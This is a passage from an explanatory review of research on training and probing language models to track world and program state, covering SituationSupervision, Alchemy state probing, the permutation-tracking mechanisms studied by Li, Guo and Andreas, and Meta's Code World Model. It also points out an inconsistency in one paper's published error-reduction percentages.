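Ranking candidate descriptions added 3.2 points on TextWorld and 1.3 on TRIP, or about six stories out of 474. Most of the improvement came from filling in the descriptions, even without ranking, especially on TRIP. The figures also come from single runs, so they are weak evidence that the next sentence helps in choosing a description.

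The researchers suggest that latent inference sometimes finds better descriptions than people design. On TextWorld, partial annotation with latent inference beat full annotation by 1.9 points for BART and 1.7 for GPT-3, but both differences could be due to chance. On TRIP, GPT-3 did 3.6 points better when all the descriptions were the researchers' own, and BART did about equally well either way.

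### Game responses and variety

A TextWorld transcript alternates between the player's actions and the game's responses, such as "You open the door" or a description of the kitchen. The main results cover only the actions. In an appendix, Li and colleagues also scored BART's game responses. BART got 40.0% whether it used text alone, 500 annotations, or 500 annotations plus latent inference. It improved only with all 1,000 annotations, to 42.9%.

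That gain of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 1.2, which makes it statistically clearer than any of BART's gains on actions. Latent inference achieved nothing here, which counts against the idea that it can replace the missing annotations. The simulator supplies only one correct response per action, so the researchers had to mark BART wrong whenever it invented different contents for a room the player had never entered. They therefore treat the scores as a lower bound. They did not test GPT-3 on responses because their use of the model was limited.

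A model could also raise its coherence by proposing the same few safe actions everywhere. To check, the researchers measured what share of the valid actions at each point appeared among the model's samples. BART's share was 11.8% from text alone, 11.9% with latent inference and 12.6% with full annotation. GPT-3's rose from 33.3% to 42.1% with latent inference, and was 40.9% with full annotation. Each model had at most five samples, so neither could cover every valid action in a room that allowed more than five. State descriptions evidently didn't make either model more repetitive. BART seems to propose a much narrower range of actions than GPT-3, which may partly explain its higher coherence.

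### The published error reductions

The preprint and the published paper contain the same main scores but summarise them differently. The preprint reports gains of 4, 7, 8.2 and 7.6 percentage points from partial annotation with latent inference. The published paper reports these as error reductions of 5%, 15%, 9% and 16% in its introduction, and as "up to an 16% reduction in errors" in its abstract.

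These reductions do not follow from the tables. The error rate is 100% minus the score, and the relative reduction is the gain divided by the text-only error rate.

| | Text-only errors | Errors with latent inference | Reduction | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, TextWorld | 20.6% | 16.6% | 4.0 / 20.6 = 19% | 5% |
| BART, TRIP | 63.5% | 56.4% | 7.1 / 63.5 = 11% | 15% |
| GPT-3, TextWorld | 32.6% | 24.4% | 8.2 / 32.6 = 25% | 9% |
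| GPT-3, TRIP | 40.5% | 32.9% | 7.6 / 40.5 = 19% | 16% |

Three of the published figures are too low and one is too high, so the errors don't consistently favor the method. Dividing the gains by the text-only scores instead gives 5%, 19%, 12% and 13%, which matches only the first published figure. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the paper, lists no correction, and the conference page for the presentation repeats the 16% without explaining it. Until someone explains it, the scores in the tables are safer to cite than the percentages in the abstract and introduction.

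## Other experiments that train models on state

### State descriptions in Alchemy

In December 2022, the month of the SituationSupervision preprint, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues published a similar method in *Baked-in State Probing*. They used Alchemy, the coloured-beaker task, so their results are directly relevant to the 2021 probing study. They fine-tuned BART to predict the next instruction, as Li and colleagues had done, but also trained it to write out every beaker's contents. They had the true contents for all 14,628 training examples, whereas SituationSupervision was meant to work with a few hundred annotations.

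They tried two ways of adding the state:

- In multitask training, the model learns to write the next instruction and, as a separate task on the same input, the state description. The total loss is *p* · *L*(state) + (1 − *p*) · *L*(next instruction), where *p* sets the balance between the tasks.
- In "randomly added state" training, the model learns with probability *p* to write the state description followed by the next instruction, as one continuous text. Otherwise it learns to write the instruction alone. It therefore gets practice at continuing from a written state, as in a scratchpad.

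Li and colleagues used a separate decoder for the state. Toshniwal and colleagues used one decoder for both the instruction and the state description, and put special markers around the state description. At test time they blocked the markers so that the model wrote only the instruction. To read off the state without a probe, they started the decoder with the opening marker and checked which of a beaker's 210 possible contents had the highest probability under the model.

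| | Perplexity | Whole states correct | Single beakers correct | Possible next instruction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.98 | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48% |
| Multitask | 2.91 | 57.8% | 92.2% | 70% |
| Randomly added state | 2.91 | 49.3% | 90.1% | 74% |

(Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text that actually comes next, so lower is better.)

The jump from 7.6% to 57.8% probably overstates the effect of state training, because the 7.6% comes from the 2021 linear probe, while the other whole-state scores come from the model's own decoder. Multitask training scores only about four points higher than the full decoder in the 2021 appendix, but that decoder was also trained on state labels, so neither comparison isolates the effect.

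Toshniwal and colleagues tested all three models on the same next-instruction task, which makes that column easier to interpret. They wrote 100 artificial cases in which they knew exactly which instructions the beakers' contents allowed. Each model ranked 100 candidate instructions, and its top choice counted as correct if someone could carry it out. Picking at random gives about 46%, so the text-only model's 48% is no better than chance. The gap between 48% and 70% is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The four-point difference between the two state-trained models is too small to mean much with so few cases.

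Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that even if text-only BART has learned the state, it most likely doesn't use it to predict the next sentence. That seems to contradict the 2021 splicing experiment, in which changing a beaker's encoding changed what the decoder wrote, but the two tests use different data and require different things of the model. Li and colleagues used synthetic instructions, and measured only whether the decoder treated two drained beakers as empty and how much the splice changed the output. Toshniwal and colleagues trained on instructions that people wrote, and measured how often the model's top-ranked instruction was possible. Whether an instruction is possible can depend on exactly what a beaker contains after several rounds of pouring and mixing.

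So both results could be right. Text-only BART may react to the word "drain" and still lose track of the other beakers. If so, "does not use its state" is too strong, and "uses too little of its state to choose well" would be more accurate. The paper does not break down its 100 cases, so it is hard to tell how many could be decided just by knowing whether a beaker was empty.

Richardson and colleagues supervised the state even more closely in *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs*. They put a marker after each sentence of a story and labelled a set of propositions at each marker as true, false or unknown. "John has the apple" becomes true when John picks it up and false when he gives it to Mary. They scored propositions with the same kind of formula as the 2021 probe, but their training also changes the encoder, so the model learns to represent the facts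 where the classifier reads them.

This worked well when the task was to report states. On TRIP, their T5 model identified the implausible story, the conflicting sentences and the physical states for 32.4% of the test pairs, compared with 9.1% for the larger model of Storks and colleagues. On the bAbI stories, it judged 98.5% of the propositions correctly. Training on states hardly improved its answers to ordinary questions about those stories, however. The model trained on both tasks answered 94.9% correctly, against 97.3% for a T5 trained on the questions alone. On a harder set of questions, which left plenty of room for improvement, it was only slightly ahead, 70.5% to 69.1%. Richardson and colleagues warned that such a model can still give answers that contradict the states it reports.

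### Two ways of tracking the same state

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines how models that had learned to report states almost perfectly did so. Each model reads a series of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and outputs the new order after each one. The training set had 900,000 such series, with the correct state at every step. The researchers chose this puzzle because many other state-tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can in principle be converted into reshuffling five objects.

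Take three objects in the order ABC and four steps:

1. Swap the first two objects.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Swap the first two.
4. Move the last object to the front.

A person would probably update the order one step at a time, from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally ACB. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that the models do this. Some models instead combine neighbouring steps in pairs before working out where any object ends up. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects. The model then combines these two results into a single swap of the last two objects, which turns ABC into ACB.

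The advantage of the pairwise method is that it needs fewer layers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a model that handled one step per layer would need 100 layers for 100 steps. Each round of combining in pairs doubles the number of steps covered, so 100 steps take only seven rounds.

Other models start with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Every reshuffling is equivalent to a series of swaps. In the example, steps 1 to 3 are one swap each and step 4 amounts to two, for a total of five. Five is odd, so ABC must have become ACB, BAC or CBA, and the model can rule out the other three orders. Parity is easy to compute because the model only has to count the steps that amount to an odd number of swaps, regardless of their order. The model does this in its early layers, then uses a version of the pairwise method to choose among the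 remaining orders.

The evidence for the two methods comes from probes and from swapping internal vectors between inputs, as in the 2021 splicing experiment. Both techniques indicated the same method for each model. Li, Guo and Andreas cautioned that a model could match the expected pattern and still work somewhat differently inside.

Both kinds of model are accurate up to about the length they trained on, and then get worse abruptly. Models that use only the pairwise method generally stay accurate on longer series. Those that use the parity shortcut often still get the parity right after they start getting the order wrong. In a side experiment, the researchers trained five copies of GPT-2 on series that grew longer in stages. All five were perfect at 25 steps, but only the two that had learned the pairwise method could handle 50. The other three had learned the parity shortcut.

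The five models' outputs were equally good at 25 steps, so correct state outputs don't show how robustly a model tracks state. Likewise, if a model trained with SituationSupervision described the state correctly throughout a five-sentence TRIP story, that would be little evidence that it could do the same for a story of fifty sentences.

Changing only the order of the training examples can change which method a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method if they had been pretrained and the parity shortcut if they had not. Training a model on another task first also affected which method it learned. Models first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity shortcut, even if they were pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have favoured the pairwise method. New models first trained to predict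 the next symbol in artificial documents with some statistical structure always learned the pairwise method. Training on random documents first did not have this effect.

One appendix experiment is especially similar to SituationSupervision. Li, Guo and Andreas added an auxiliary loss that trained an early layer to encode the parity, and the models consistently learned the parity shortcut. Although parity is a true and relevant fact about the state, supervising it led to the less robust method. Models usually generalized better when the extra classifier had to predict the latest step as well as the parity. A partial state description might similarly teach a model a shortcut that fails later, although the researchers didn't test this with descriptions in ordinary language.

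The result may not carry over directly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by the kind of update they involve, from an easier class in which each update sets a new value to the hardest, in which updates can interact without restriction. Reshuffling five objects belongs to the hardest class, while locking a door or draining a beaker only sets a value, as do many events in TextWorld and TRIP. Those events have no parity to exploit, so any shortcuts would have to be different. Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether models use either method for situations described in natural language. A year later, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* still described earlier research on the mechanisms behind state changes as confined to toy models.

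In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li suggested that instead of making models draw inferences in a human-like sequence, "perhaps we should cater to the approaches they naturally use". One option would be to give a model more layers to compute with, instead of having it write out more reasoning, as is current practice. This differs considerably from the prompted version of SituationSupervision, which uses written state descriptions.

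### Program states

Writing out the state works very well for computer programs, though. Programs also remove the main burden of state training, because the software that runs a program can record the value of every variable after every line. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team used such records on a large scale to train Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. If *x* is 3 and the program runs the line v = x + 1, the model learns to predict that *v* is now 4. The team recorded more than 120 million Python functions this way and added the records to the training text between general pretraining and fine-tuning. According to *Debugging code world models* (2026), the resulting model can simulate program execution.

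To find out what the records contributed, the team trained four smaller models (8 billion parameters each) on different data mixtures. All scores are percentages.

| Special data added | Predict a function's output | Find an input that gives a certain output | Fix real software problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and program states | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
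| Code changes, program states and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on program states raised the score for predicting outputs by 29 points, far more than any gain from SituationSupervision on TextWorld or TRIP. But it did not improve the score for fixing software, which fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one problem in 500. A plausible reason is that predicting an output consists almost entirely of tracking variables, whereas fixing a program also involves finding the fault and deciding what the code should do.

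The last row adds recordings of an AI agent working on software, including what the computer returned after each command. The score for fixing problems rose by 3.7 points, or about one and a half standard errors if each problem counts once. The team didn't train a model on these recordings without program states, so the table can't show whether the states contributed to the rise.

At run time, the finished 32-billion-parameter model gave a function's output correctly 66.6% of the time when it answered directly and 87.7% of the time when it first wrote out the variables after every line. Ordinary written reasoning reached 94.3% but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for writing out the variables. The gain from writing them out fits Nye and colleagues' 2021 scratchpad results on simple programs. The model had seen enough recorded states to write them reliably, and about 97% of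 the states it predicted in this test matched the real ones exactly.

### Agents and newer models

Researchers have also trained language agents, which act on websites or in other software, to predict the consequences of their actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent tries different actions and learns to predict the text of the resulting state, such as the error message that appears after it enters an invalid date. The same model then learns which actions to take. As in SituationSupervision, state prediction is an auxiliary task that the finished agent doesn't have to perform, but the agent learns to predict what will happen next, while BART's state decoder described what was already true.

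*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares several such designs. Some train the agent with an auxiliary loss for predicting the next observation. SPA writes true states into the agent's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and RWML rewards predictions close to the true next state. All of these produce agents that run without a separate world model, while CoMAP keeps its world model in the finished agent. Developers choosing between the two approaches face much the same trade-off as those choosing between the fine-tuned and prompted versions of SituationSupervision.

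A model trained to report the state may still not use it. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) finds that models that answer questions about images can report a spatial fact correctly in one kind of question and fail to apply it in another. This is the second of the two errors in Li's thesis, in which the model has a correct state but doesn't act on it. The paper proposes training the model to write each fact in one fixed form wherever it comes up, for example "chair; count; 5", and supervising the state after every step of a change. This is meant to connect the state to its use, a connection that the auxiliary loss in SituationSupervision doesn't train directly.

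Larger models may need less of this help. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) tested how well models follow entities through naturalistic stories without fine-tuning. Models with fewer than a billion parameters showed the ability, and accuracy rose with size until it exceeded that of people. Both models and people did worse as the situations became more complicated. Earlier work had found robust tracking only in large models trained heavily on code, so the size at which tracking appears seems to depend a good deal on the test. Training models to follow instructions improved explicit tracking but not implicit tracking, which suggests that the models had already learned the underlying ability from ordinary text.

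In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, published in UChicago CS's *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems* (2026), Li argues that language models learn structured internal models of the world, their users and themselves, and that developers can use these to build more reliable agents. Li acknowledges that models still invent facts, adapt poorly to users and give unfaithful explanations of their own behaviour, but does not regard these failures as inevitable in neural networks. The abstract cites research on how models represent and update the state of the world. It also describes external software that helps a model ask about and keep track of a person's preferences, and training that enables models to explain their own computations faithfully.
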